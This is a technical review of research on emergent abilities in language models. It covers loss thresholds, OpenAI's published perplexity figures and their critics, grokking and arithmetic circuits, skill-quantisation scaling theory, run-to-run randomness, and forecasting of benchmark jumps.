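Du and colleagues proposed plotting scores against a model's training loss. Loss depends on both the model's size and how long it was trained, so a small model trained for a long time can reach the same loss as a large one trained briefly.

The researchers trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of text, four parts English to one part Chinese, with the same tokenizer and design. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers saved and tested a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. The 12 test datasets covered six kinds of task, each in English and in Chinese.

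For each dataset, scores plotted against loss formed a single curve regardless of model size. On eight of the 12, including TriviaQA, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam set C-Eval, the math word problem set GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter model passed this threshold after enough training.

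Du and colleagues were surprised that the four datasets shared a threshold, since they differ in language, prompt and form of answer. The datasets are less varied than they seem, though, because they cover only two kinds of task, exams and word problems, each in two languages. The evidence for the threshold also comes from only the three main models. All 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on these datasets, so their results don't show where performance starts to rise.

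Question format doesn't explain the difference between the two groups. RACE, a reading-comprehension test, uses multiple-choice questions with solved examples, as MMLU does, yet its scores rose steadily. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty matters more. RACE supplies the article that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge from school, university or professional training.

None of the 12 datasets tests plain addition. Du and colleagues suggest that a model could learn some patterns in its training text, such as addition, while it still predicts the rest of the text poorly. If so, addition could have its own loss threshold or no threshold at all.

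### Partial credit did not remove the threshold

Du and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule had created the threshold by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval in two other ways. One was the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which, like accuracy, began to improve only when the loss fell below the threshold.

The other was the Brier score, here the sum of the squared errors on all the options. Lower is better, and a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores 0.75. The models' Brier scores were already improving while their loss was above the threshold, but they were still no better than 0.75. A model that put all its confidence in one option at random would average 1.5. It could halve that score by giving each option 25% instead, without learning any answers. Smooth Brier scores on multiple-choice tasks, such as those in LaMDA's results, may therefore hide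 a threshold.

This is better than most earlier evidence, because the researchers compared many saved copies of each model and checked what guessing would score. But they rescored only the two exam datasets. On GSM8K, the models wrote out their reasoning and got credit only for the right final answer. Their accuracy at individual steps might have been rising before the loss reached 2.2.

### A bend is not a jump

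Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that models with a higher loss lack and models with a lower loss have. Taken literally, that covers every ability, since an untrained network has a very high loss and can't do anything. The formula they add is more specific. With the score rescaled so that random guessing counts as zero, it is

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss, η is the threshold, and f is a function that rises as the loss falls.

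The formula allows for a jump at η, but the results do not show one. Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs" below the threshold. Suppose accuracy is 25% at every loss above 2.2 and rises by one percentage point for each 0.01 that loss falls below 2.2. A model with a loss of 2.21 scores 25%, and one with a loss of 2.19 scores 26%. The slope changes at the threshold, but accuracy does not jump.

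Even the bend could be less abrupt than the formula implies. If accuracy improved very slowly while loss was still above the threshold, the improvement could be too small to distinguish from the variation between saved copies of the model. The results still count against the idea that every ability grows steadily once researchers choose the right score. They suggest that some abilities barely improve for a long stretch of training and then improve fairly steadily.

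To convert the threshold into a model size, Du and colleagues use a scaling law with a floor, L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the lowest loss that any model could reach. The score then leaves chance level at

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Because α is small, a slight error in the loss threshold greatly changes the number of parameters needed to reach it. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 and no floor on the loss, lowering the threshold from 2.25 to 2.15 requires about 1.8 times as many parameters, even though both values round to roughly 2.2.

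The bend in GPT-3's addition scores is at least as clear when they are plotted against loss as against model size, though these are exact-match scores. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives an estimated loss of 2.57 for the 350-million-parameter model, 2.06 for the 6.7-billion one and 1.60 for the largest. From the first model to the second, loss fell by about 0.5 and accuracy on three-digit addition rose by less than half a percentage point. From the second to the largest, loss fell by slightly less than 0.5 and accuracy rose by almost 80 points.

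### The number 2.2 belongs to one set of models

Loss depends on the text as well as the model. Computer code, for example, is easier to predict than most prose, so a model can have a much lower loss on code without being any more capable. Du and colleagues acknowledge that losses from different training datasets are not directly comparable. Patel and Han compared their models on benchmarks instead, because the models had trained on different text.

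The threshold also depends on the tokenizer. If a new tokenizer merged every pair of old tokens into one, the loss per token would double, and a threshold of 2.2 would become 4.4, even if the model gave every passage the same probability as before. Du and colleagues suggest testing models on a shared public text and adjusting for vocabulary size, which would make comparisons fairer. Abilities might still appear at different losses, because models trained on different mixtures of data can reach the same average loss by predicting different kinds of text well.

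The loss threshold of 2.2 doesn't carry over to GPT-3. Its 13-billion-parameter model has an estimated loss of 1.96, yet Wei and colleagues list MMLU as emerging only in the 175-billion-parameter model.

Du and colleagues also looked at two outside model families, LLaMA and Pythia. They read LLaMA's losses and scores off graphs in its original paper and found that models of different sizes mostly fell on the same curve. This supports using loss as the horizontal axis, but it doesn't test the threshold, because the six LLaMA tests covered factual questions and common sense, the kinds of task on which their own models had improved from the start. Early in training, the largest LLaMA model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. Du and colleagues think smoothing of the published graphs may be responsible.

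### OpenAI's loss figures

OpenAI's chief scientist made a much larger claim about loss and ability in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), arguing that learning to predict a very large body of data produces an intelligence that most other techniques harness. He published the log-perplexity (another name for loss) of the company's base models, and argued that developers should use it to compare models and to inform shared safety standards.

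The figures cover 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR. OpenAI measured them all on the same text, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main values. A Chinese news report, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), describes the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. The middle column below converts each loss into the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token.

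| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Associated ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | New abilities in advanced mathematics and cybersecurity |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further major abilities, not specified |

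The typical next-token probability rose by only about ten percentage points between the model behind the first ChatGPT and one that solved open mathematical problems. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, though he finds it fascinating how well it still tracks the performance people notice.

OpenAI measured the losses of the existing models, but the evidence linking those losses to abilities is much weaker, because Pachocki matched well-known achievements to points on the curve after they had happened. Du and colleagues gave every saved copy of their models the same questions and found that copies with losses above the threshold did no better than guessing. Pachocki's list doesn't include such a comparison, so it doesn't establish, for example, that a model with a loss of 0.82 lacked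 the cybersecurity skills of one with a loss of 0.79. Many things besides loss changed between 2022 and 2026, and a list of achievements in order of release date would look much the same.

In a reply quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which abilities would appear at which loss. He is right that the list is not a successful forecast. The entry for 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, but a weak one, because it names no ability whose absence would prove it wrong. According to 杨's report, Pachocki thinks people may not even have tests for these abilities yet.

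The lowest loss a model could reach on OpenAI's code is also unknown, so nobody knows how much of the remaining loss a better model could remove. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable loss if this floor were 0.60, but only a fifth if it were 0.30. Pachocki notes that small improvements could bring large gains in ability as models approach the floor, but that makes it harder to interpret equal drops in loss.

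### Is the shape of the curve real?

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the published losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on risks from AI, worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. Every model predicted the same text, so random quirks in the text should partly cancel when comparing models. But the text is a small sample from one company's codebase, so the losses could still misrepresent what the models can do elsewhere.

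Mowshowitz mentions a more specific worry, that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and GPT-4o switched to the newer o200k. A tokenizer that needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code would raise GPT-4's loss per token from 0.91 to about 0.96 with no change in the model's predictions. That would cancel out more than two years of progress at the earlier rate. An uncorrected switch could therefore have made progress before 2026 look slower than it was, and the later acceleration look larger.

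Ord also objected that newer models train with more emphasis on code, so a test on code may exaggerate their general progress. OpenAI's graph plots losses against time, but Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute, which would help show whether the models were improving faster for a given amount of compute or OpenAI was using more of it.

Broader measures of ability did not speed up in the same way. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested, as a possible explanation, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This was only a hypothesis, in a research note that had less review than METR's usual reports. If the sharp fall in loss is real, it evidently does not translate into benchmark scores at a fixed rate.

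### Abilities that improved while loss stood still

OpenAI's models provide a stronger objection to a simple threshold. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The models improved greatly over that period, and he attributes this almost entirely to post-training and the move to reasoning models. Post-training is everything developers do after the model has learned to predict text. It includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results.

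Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. He attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason before it answers doesn't lower its loss either, though it can make a large difference to what the model achieves.

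The threshold idea could still hold if low loss makes an ability possible and post-training brings it out. Pachocki's account of GPT-4 fits this view, since he credits its base model with the chain-of-thought ability that later reasoning models built on. The view is plausible but hard to test, because when a base model fails at a task, researchers can't easily tell whether it lacks the potential or nobody has found the right training.

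In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stressed that it does not reflect reinforcement learning.

A very capable model can also have a high loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z because it gives every token containing one a probability of zero. Its loss on any text with a Z would be infinite, but it could still be highly capable at almost everything else. That trick would be easy to spot, but they expect that subtler versions exist. They also point out that a company might stop training its models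 mainly to predict the next token, which would change what the loss means.

### How much improvement does loss miss?

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the share of progress that happens without any change in loss. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Because the models' parameters are public, he could measure the loss of their base models himself. To make the losses comparable, he adjusted for differences between tokenizers and measured loss on text that appeared after the models' training data ended.

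He then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its base model's loss and its release date. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. For models with the same loss, the predicted score rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The yearly rise at equal loss was therefore 52% of the yearly improvement in the best open-weight models, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

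So at a fixed loss, open-weight models improved about half as fast as the leading models did overall. Ivanov also tested web pages and miscellaneous text, and the result hardly changed, which suggests Ord's concern about code doesn't matter much, at least for these models. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models. Nineteen models are a small sample, and the release date is a proxy for everything that changed over time, including better post-training, longer reasoning and perhaps more practice on tasks like those in the benchmarks.

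An index that averages many tests can't show whether a particular ability has a threshold, just as average loss couldn't show when GPT-3 would learn to add. But if scores keep rising at a fixed loss, the loss at which a given ability appears will also change. A task that required a certain loss in January 2025 may have been possible at a higher loss by mid-2026.

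## What changes inside a network when it learns to add?

Researchers examine the numbers a network computes between reading a sum and answering it, because its score and loss don't show how it arrives at its answers. This is easiest in small networks that learn only arithmetic, where researchers can follow the learning process from the first training step to the last.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters on tables of operations such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, as the hours do on a clock. Each number was a separate symbol, so the input contained no digits. They trained each network on a random share of a table and had it fill in the rest, a task they compare to a Sudoku.

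A network trained on half of the division table got nearly all of its training examples right in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half, which it hadn't trained on, it barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get nearly everything right. Power and colleagues named this delayed success "grokking". The improvement came late, but it could have taken up to 900,000 steps, so it wasn't necessarily quick.

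Long delays were typical when the network had barely enough examples to learn the operation. With more examples, the scores on the two parts of the table rose at closer to the same time. The training method also matters. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic-like data, so arithmetic is neither necessary nor sufficient for grokking.

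### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network adds. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 50 gives 37. The training data covered 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the network learned to add the others too.

The network treats each number as an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes k × a/113 of a full turn, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. If A and B are the angles for the two numbers, their sum follows from identities familiar from school:

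cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The network's middle layers compute these products. The sum wraps round automatically, because a full turn leads back to the start. For each possible answer c, with angle C, the last layer then computes cos(A + B − C), which is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise.

One frequency is not enough to pick out the right answer. At frequency 14, an answer that is too large by 8 is off by 112/113 of a full turn, so its cosine is 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's cosine of 1. The network therefore adds the cosines for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the wrong one scores about 1.4.

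Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies made the loss much higher. Keeping only those five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making the predictions slightly worse.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks learn multiplication modulo a prime number by turning it into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 (which is 3²) by 6 (which is 3³), one can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. Earlier researchers had found a clutter of frequencies in these networks and suspected a messier method. The clutter disappears when the numbers are ordered by exponent, so a network's method can look untidy just because of how researchers analyze it.

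### The circuit grew before the score did

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. Once Nanda and colleagues knew what the finished circuit looked like, they went back through the training run to see when it had formed.

By epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training examples), the network had memorised its examples without using the five frequencies. Training and test losses then hardly moved until epoch 9,400. During that time, the loss calculated using only the five frequencies began to fall, while the training loss calculated without them rose, so the network was coming to depend more on the circuit and less on memory. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised answers faded and the test loss suddenly dropped.

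The fading came from weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the parameters towards zero. The circuit solves the problem with smaller parameters than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks in this study did not grok.

In this case the network's behaviour jumped while the computation behind it changed gradually. All-or-nothing scoring did not cause the jump, since the test loss also dropped suddenly. The steady progress appeared only in measures based on the finished circuit. Nobody could have used these measures as a warning during training, because they would not have known which five frequencies to look for. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

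Their explanation may not apply to GPT-3. The small network went through the same few thousand examples tens of thousands of times, whereas a language model usually reads a document once or a few times and has much less chance to memorise it. With enough data, Nanda and colleagues found no gap between the training and test losses, but both still fell sharply. A network can therefore learn suddenly without a long period of memorising first.

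### Ordinary sums and reversed answers

*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* studies ordinary addition of numbers with up to three digits, which, unlike modular addition, involves digits and carrying. The researchers trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters from scratch, with each character as a separate token. When the answers were written normally, the model's accuracy levelled off a little above 85%, even with 10,000 examples. When they were written backwards, so that the answer to 128 + 367 appeared as 594 instead of 495, the model went from failing to adding perfectly somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples.

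Writing the answer backwards makes each step easier, because the network needs only two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 to find the next digit. In the usual order, which GPT-3 had to use, the first digit of the answer can depend on every digit of both numbers. For example, 555 + 444 is 999, but 555 + 445 is 1000.

The researchers explain the sudden rise by comparing addition to filling in a table. For two-digit sums, the table has 100 rows and 100 columns, and the entry in row i and column j is i + j. The table has rank 2, so every row is a combination of the same two patterns (a constant and a steady count). Any three rows and three columns cross at nine entries, and eight of them determine the ninth.

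If only a few entries are known, hardly any of these blocks has eight of its nine entries, so the rest of the table stays blank. With enough known entries, some blocks can be completed, and their new entries help complete others until the whole table is full. The researchers gave the same two-digit sums to their transformer and to an algorithm that completes rank-2 tables. Both went from failure to near-perfect answers at around 1,500 examples.

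This explains well how a learner could improve suddenly as its training data grows steadily, but the transformer was not simply completing a table. If no training example contains the number 357, row 357 of the table is empty and the algorithm can't fill it. When the researchers left 500 numbers out of the training data for three-digit sums, the transformer with reversed answers still solved essentially all the sums that contained them. It must have learned something about digits, so the matching thresholds may be partly a coincidence.

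The transformer also did not learn a general method of addition. When no training example had a 5 in the units place, it solved only 66% of the sums that did. It also struggled with numbers longer than those in its training data, and even with numbers of a skipped length when the training data included both shorter and longer ones.

Showing every step of the calculation reduced the number of examples needed for perfect addition to about 1,000, although each example was much longer. Like reversing the answers, this moved the jump in accuracy without changing the size of the network.

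### Inside Llama, OLMo and Gemma

Large language models are much harder to analyze. Baeumel and colleagues searched two Llama 3 models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 for groups of neurons that each handle one digit of a three-digit sum. Llama and OLMo receive a number such as 347 as a single token, so the input doesn't force them to work digit by digit.

The researchers ranked neurons by how reliably their activity distinguished problems in one column, such as 7 + 1 from 1 + 2 in the units. Then they swapped the activity of a group of neurons between two sums. Given 347 + 231, the model should answer 578. If the units neurons are given their activity from 261 + 512, whose answer is 773, only the last digit should change, making the answer 573.

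The table shows how often the swap changed the model's top answer to exactly the one that the researchers expected.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These rates are impressive because a swap that disturbed the model at random would almost never produce the expected number. But the swaps also failed often, particularly in the largest model, so the neuron groups are probably not the whole mechanism. The groups are also large. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, they contain about 60% of the neurons in each layer that the researchers examined. Another limitation is that the main experiments left out sums with carries, which make the columns depend on one another. Baeumel and colleagues report that these sums use the same mechanisms, but they tested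 this only in the smaller Llama.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add differently. According to Baeumel and colleagues' summary of a 2025 study by Lindsey and co-authors, one pathway in the model estimates the size of the answer while another finds its last digit. For 47 + 38, an estimate of 80 to 89 and a last digit of 5 would be enough. Any ten consecutive numbers include only one that ends in 5, so the model can get the right answer without carrying.

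This method gets harder as numbers get longer. To land within about 5 of the answer, an estimate can be off by about 5% when the answer is near 100, but by only about 0.5% when it is near 1,000. A model that relied on this method would do well on short sums and badly on long ones, as GPT-3 did. Many other methods would produce the same pattern, though.

### One method or many rules of thumb?

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers or the result. One neuron, for example, most strongly promotes the answers 5, 005 and 05. None of these neurons can add alone, but enough of them together can pick out the right number.

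Baeumel and colleagues present their digit groups as evidence that the network's method is more orderly than a bag of heuristics. The two descriptions are compatible, because a group that handles the units could itself consist of many neurons that each follow a simple rule. The circuit for addition modulo 113 is similar in that each of its five frequencies gives a high score to many wrong answers, and only the right answer gets a high score from all five. In all of these accounts, the network combines several incomplete clues instead of adding column by column as a child would.

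A model may also use different components for different sums. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) tested Google's Gemma-2-2b on sums of numbers with one to eight digits. They measured the importance of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, by copying its output from one sum into another. The important heads fell into three broad patterns: one for numbers of equal length, one for sums where only one number has a single digit, and one for all other sums.

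Sun and colleagues say in their summary that the model adds four-digit and eight-digit numbers differently, but their detailed results put those sums in the same group. The method seems to depend more on whether the two numbers have the same length than on how long they are. Even that is uncertain, because when the numbers differ in length, digits with the same place value are in different positions, and the model may just need other attention heads to find them. Sun and colleagues call these differences phase transitions, but they compared different sums in one trained model, not a model before and after it learned to add.

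The studies of large models describe newer models that can already add, which limits their use in explaining GPT-3's jump. Baeumel and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama, but the smaller one solved every test sum, so the comparison can't show what a model lacks when it fails. To explain the jump, researchers would have to look for the same circuits in the GPT-3 models with 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters, but OpenAI did not publish those models' weights. The two smaller models may have had no addition circuit, a weak one, or a working one whose output was overridden by other parts of the network.

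### How sudden skills add up to a smooth loss

A single task makes up too little of the text for a sudden improvement on it to show in the average loss. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives the scaling law itself from abrupt learning. In its model, predicting text requires separate skills and facts, called quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and learns the most frequently useful ones first.

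Number the skills from the most to the least used, and suppose that the chance of needing skill j for a random token is proportional to j^−(a+1). Suppose also that each token depends on one skill, and that learning any skill reduces the loss on its tokens by the same amount. A network with the first n skills then has an avoidable loss on every token that needs a later one. The total is proportional to

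(n+1)^−(a+1) + (n+2)^−(a+1) + … ≈ n^−a / a

The approximation replaces the sum with the integral of x^−(a+1) from n to infinity. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model size N, so the avoidable loss follows a scaling law, falling as N^−a, even though every skill appears all at once.

Learning one more skill lowers a network's loss too little to see. It removes about a/n of the avoidable loss, where a is the scaling exponent and n is the number of skills the network already has. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076, a network with 1,000 skills would remove less than 0.01% of its avoidable loss by learning the next one, even if a whole task depended on that skill.

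In this model, performance on a task improves suddenly if the task depends on a single skill or on several skills close together on the list, and gradually if its skills are spread along the list. This would fit the contrast between GPT-3's results on addition and on TriviaQA, since all three-digit sums could share the same few skills, while general-knowledge questions each need a different fact.

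Michaud and colleagues first tested their idea on an artificial problem that satisfied its assumptions. It consisted of 500 kinds of puzzle, some much more common than others. Each kind required a network to determine whether three particular bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of ones. Small networks learned each kind at a fairly definite model size or amount of data, while the average loss followed a power law.

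Michaud and colleagues then measured the loss of the Pythia language models on about 10 million tokens of real text. The loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at a particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting the tokens that improved at several sizes takes several skills, but they admit that it might be simpler to assume that learning is gradual. Some of the abrupt drops could be noise, since there was only one training run per size.

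They also tried to find the skills directly, by grouping tokens that would change the network's parameters in similar ways. One group consisted of tokens that continued a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, while the model's scaling law implied −1.08. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the two values are consistent, but the result is also consistent with many other theories.

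The model's prediction for training steps fits less well. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it comes up, the avoidable loss should fall as a power of the number of training steps, with an exponent of a/(a+1), or 0.071 for a = 0.076. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that such predictions are usually too low, although the model's predictions for network size can be accurate. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the same theory to language models trained repeatedly on a limited amount of text. Repetition can't supply rare skills that the text doesn't contain, so the benefit of a larger language model depends on how much different text is available.

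The quantisation model assumes that skills are all-or-nothing, so its success in producing a smooth loss curve is no evidence that they are.

### Runs that differ only by chance

Random starting values can decide whether a network learns a skill, as with the small transformers mentioned earlier, some of which succeeded while others of the same size failed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained these networks to add, using sums with up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40-digit sums. They wrote the answers with the digits in reverse order and added hints that marked matching digits.

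Suppose a model's chance of success is 20% at one size, 50% at the next and 80% at the third. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success, at either the second or the third size. The results would look like evidence of a critical size, even though the chance of success rose steadily.

Zhao and colleagues found a real minimum size for adding numbers longer than those in training. Networks with one layer never managed these longer sums, however wide they were, even though they solved every sum of the lengths they had trained on. At three layers, some runs suddenly succeeded, but success became the most common result only in larger networks. A single run at each size would therefore probably have placed the jump at too large a size.

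The runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues graded each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, so exact-match scoring did not create the split.

Their evidence from language models is harder to interpret. They took the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, and reset its last attention layer and its output layer. They then trained it further in 80 separate runs on news text mixed with 10% exam questions from MMLU. Some runs scored near zero and others 25% or more. Guessing gives 25%, so the runs differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer in the required format, not in how much it knew. The 1.5-billion-parameter version learned the format in every run.

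It is unclear how much of this applies to GPT-3. Results vary especially widely between training runs when the test uses sums longer than any in the training data, and usually vary less on familiar kinds of problems.

### The order in which skills arrive

Chance affects whether and when a network learns something, but the order of learning appears to be fairly stable. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through their first trillion tokens of training. They tested about 20 saved copies of each model on 91 simple tasks and noted when each model's accuracy on a task first passed a fixed level.

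The models learned copying first, followed by tasks such as capitalizing letters and extracting a fact from a passage. Logic and simple world knowledge came later, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which the two models learned the tasks averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64, even though the models came from four families with different training data.

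Some tasks combined others. To turn "write" into "WRITING", a model must form the *-ing* word and put it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined skill appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19, it appeared before one of the parts, and in 3 it appeared before both. A model can't combine skills it doesn't have, so these exceptions suggest that the tests of the parts were sometimes harder for other reasons. The three most extreme cases all involved naming the first letter of a word.

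The agreement also depends on how it is measured. Liu and colleagues put all tasks a model never learned in a shared last place, which may raise the correlations if the models failed at the same tasks. When they recorded when each model reached a given fraction of its own best score, the correlations dropped substantially. They argue that this measure is misleading because a weak model can reach most of its best score while still being bad at the task. That is reasonable, but it means that models become competent at tasks in a similar order, not that they necessarily improve in a similar order.

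The study supports the idea that larger skills depend on smaller ones, which the quantisation model leaves out by treating skills as independent. It can't show whether each skill arrived suddenly, because with so few saved copies, a change that took several billion tokens would look the same as an instant one. The skills tend to arrive in the same order in every model, but not necessarily at the same time.

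### From a jump in training to a jump in size

Grokking is a change in one network during training, while GPT-3's jump is a difference between finished networks of different sizes. Grokking could cause that jump if every GPT-3 model would eventually learn three-digit addition abruptly, and larger models would do so after fewer tokens. OpenAI stopped training all eight models at 300 billion tokens. The models that had learned to add by then would do well and the others would fail, so accuracy would rise sharply with model size.

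In that case, the smaller models only needed more training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model caught up this way when it eventually passed Du and colleagues' loss threshold for exam questions.

Alternatively, the smaller GPT-3 models may have had too few layers to add, or too little capacity to learn an addition circuit along with everything else. Longer training would not have fixed a shortage of layers, just as greater width did not help Zhao and colleagues' one-layer networks. Size alone is unlikely to have been the obstacle, since Muffo and colleagues taught GPT-2 Small to add five-digit numbers by separating the digits. But they trained it specifically on sums, while a network trained on general text has to learn addition alongside thousands of more common skills.

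Training one of the smaller GPT-3 models well beyond 300 billion tokens would help to decide between these explanations. If the model suddenly began to add, its original training had ended too early, but if it never did, its size or training text was probably holding it back. Brown and colleagues reported no such run.

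## Can a jump be predicted before the larger model is trained?

In a fair test, forecasters fit a formula to the scores of small models only, write down the score it predicts for a larger model, and then train that model or look up its result. Drawing a smooth curve through all the scores afterwards doesn't test prediction, because the larger model's score was used to draw the curve.

GPT-3's three-digit addition shows how much easier it is to choose a good fit once the larger model's result is known. One formula assumes that −ln(score) falls as a power of model size. It predicts that the 175-billion-parameter model will solve about 10% of the sums when fitted to all seven models up to 13 billion parameters, and 82% when fitted only to the two largest of the seven. The model solved 80.4%. Anyone who knew that result could defend the second fit by arguing that the smallest models were only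 guessing, but someone with just the seven scores would have had little reason to trust a line through two points.

Most published tests are backtests, in which researchers fit a formula without using the score of an existing large model, then compare the formula's prediction with that score. Because the researchers already know the score, they can adjust their method until the prediction matches it.

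### A forecast recorded in advance

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast that comes close to the fair test. It covered HumanEval, a set of problems that require writing short Python functions. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted a power law to the average of −ln(pass rate), where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training finished, using only information from before it began. The predictions were very accurate for one of six difficulty groups and almost as good for four others. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

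OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. But a sudden ability would show up on problems that small models never solve. The average logarithm of the pass rate is also harder to interpret than a score. Two problems with pass rates of 100% and 1% have the same average logarithm as two with pass rates of 10%, although about half of all attempts succeed on the first pair and only a tenth on the second.

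Some trends also reversed. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 did well.

### Sampling until a success

A model that scores zero on an ordinary test may still succeed once in 20,000 attempts. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured such low rates by having a model answer the same question until it had been right once or twice, or had made about 100,000 attempts. They then estimated the success rate by dividing the number of successes by the number of attempts.

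They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted the same kind of power law for −ln(success rate) to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the success rate of the largest. They tried both one curve for the whole test and a separate curve for each question. When a question was too hard to give enough successes, they estimated the success rate from the loss on the correct answer.

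| Test | Actual score | One curve | A curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

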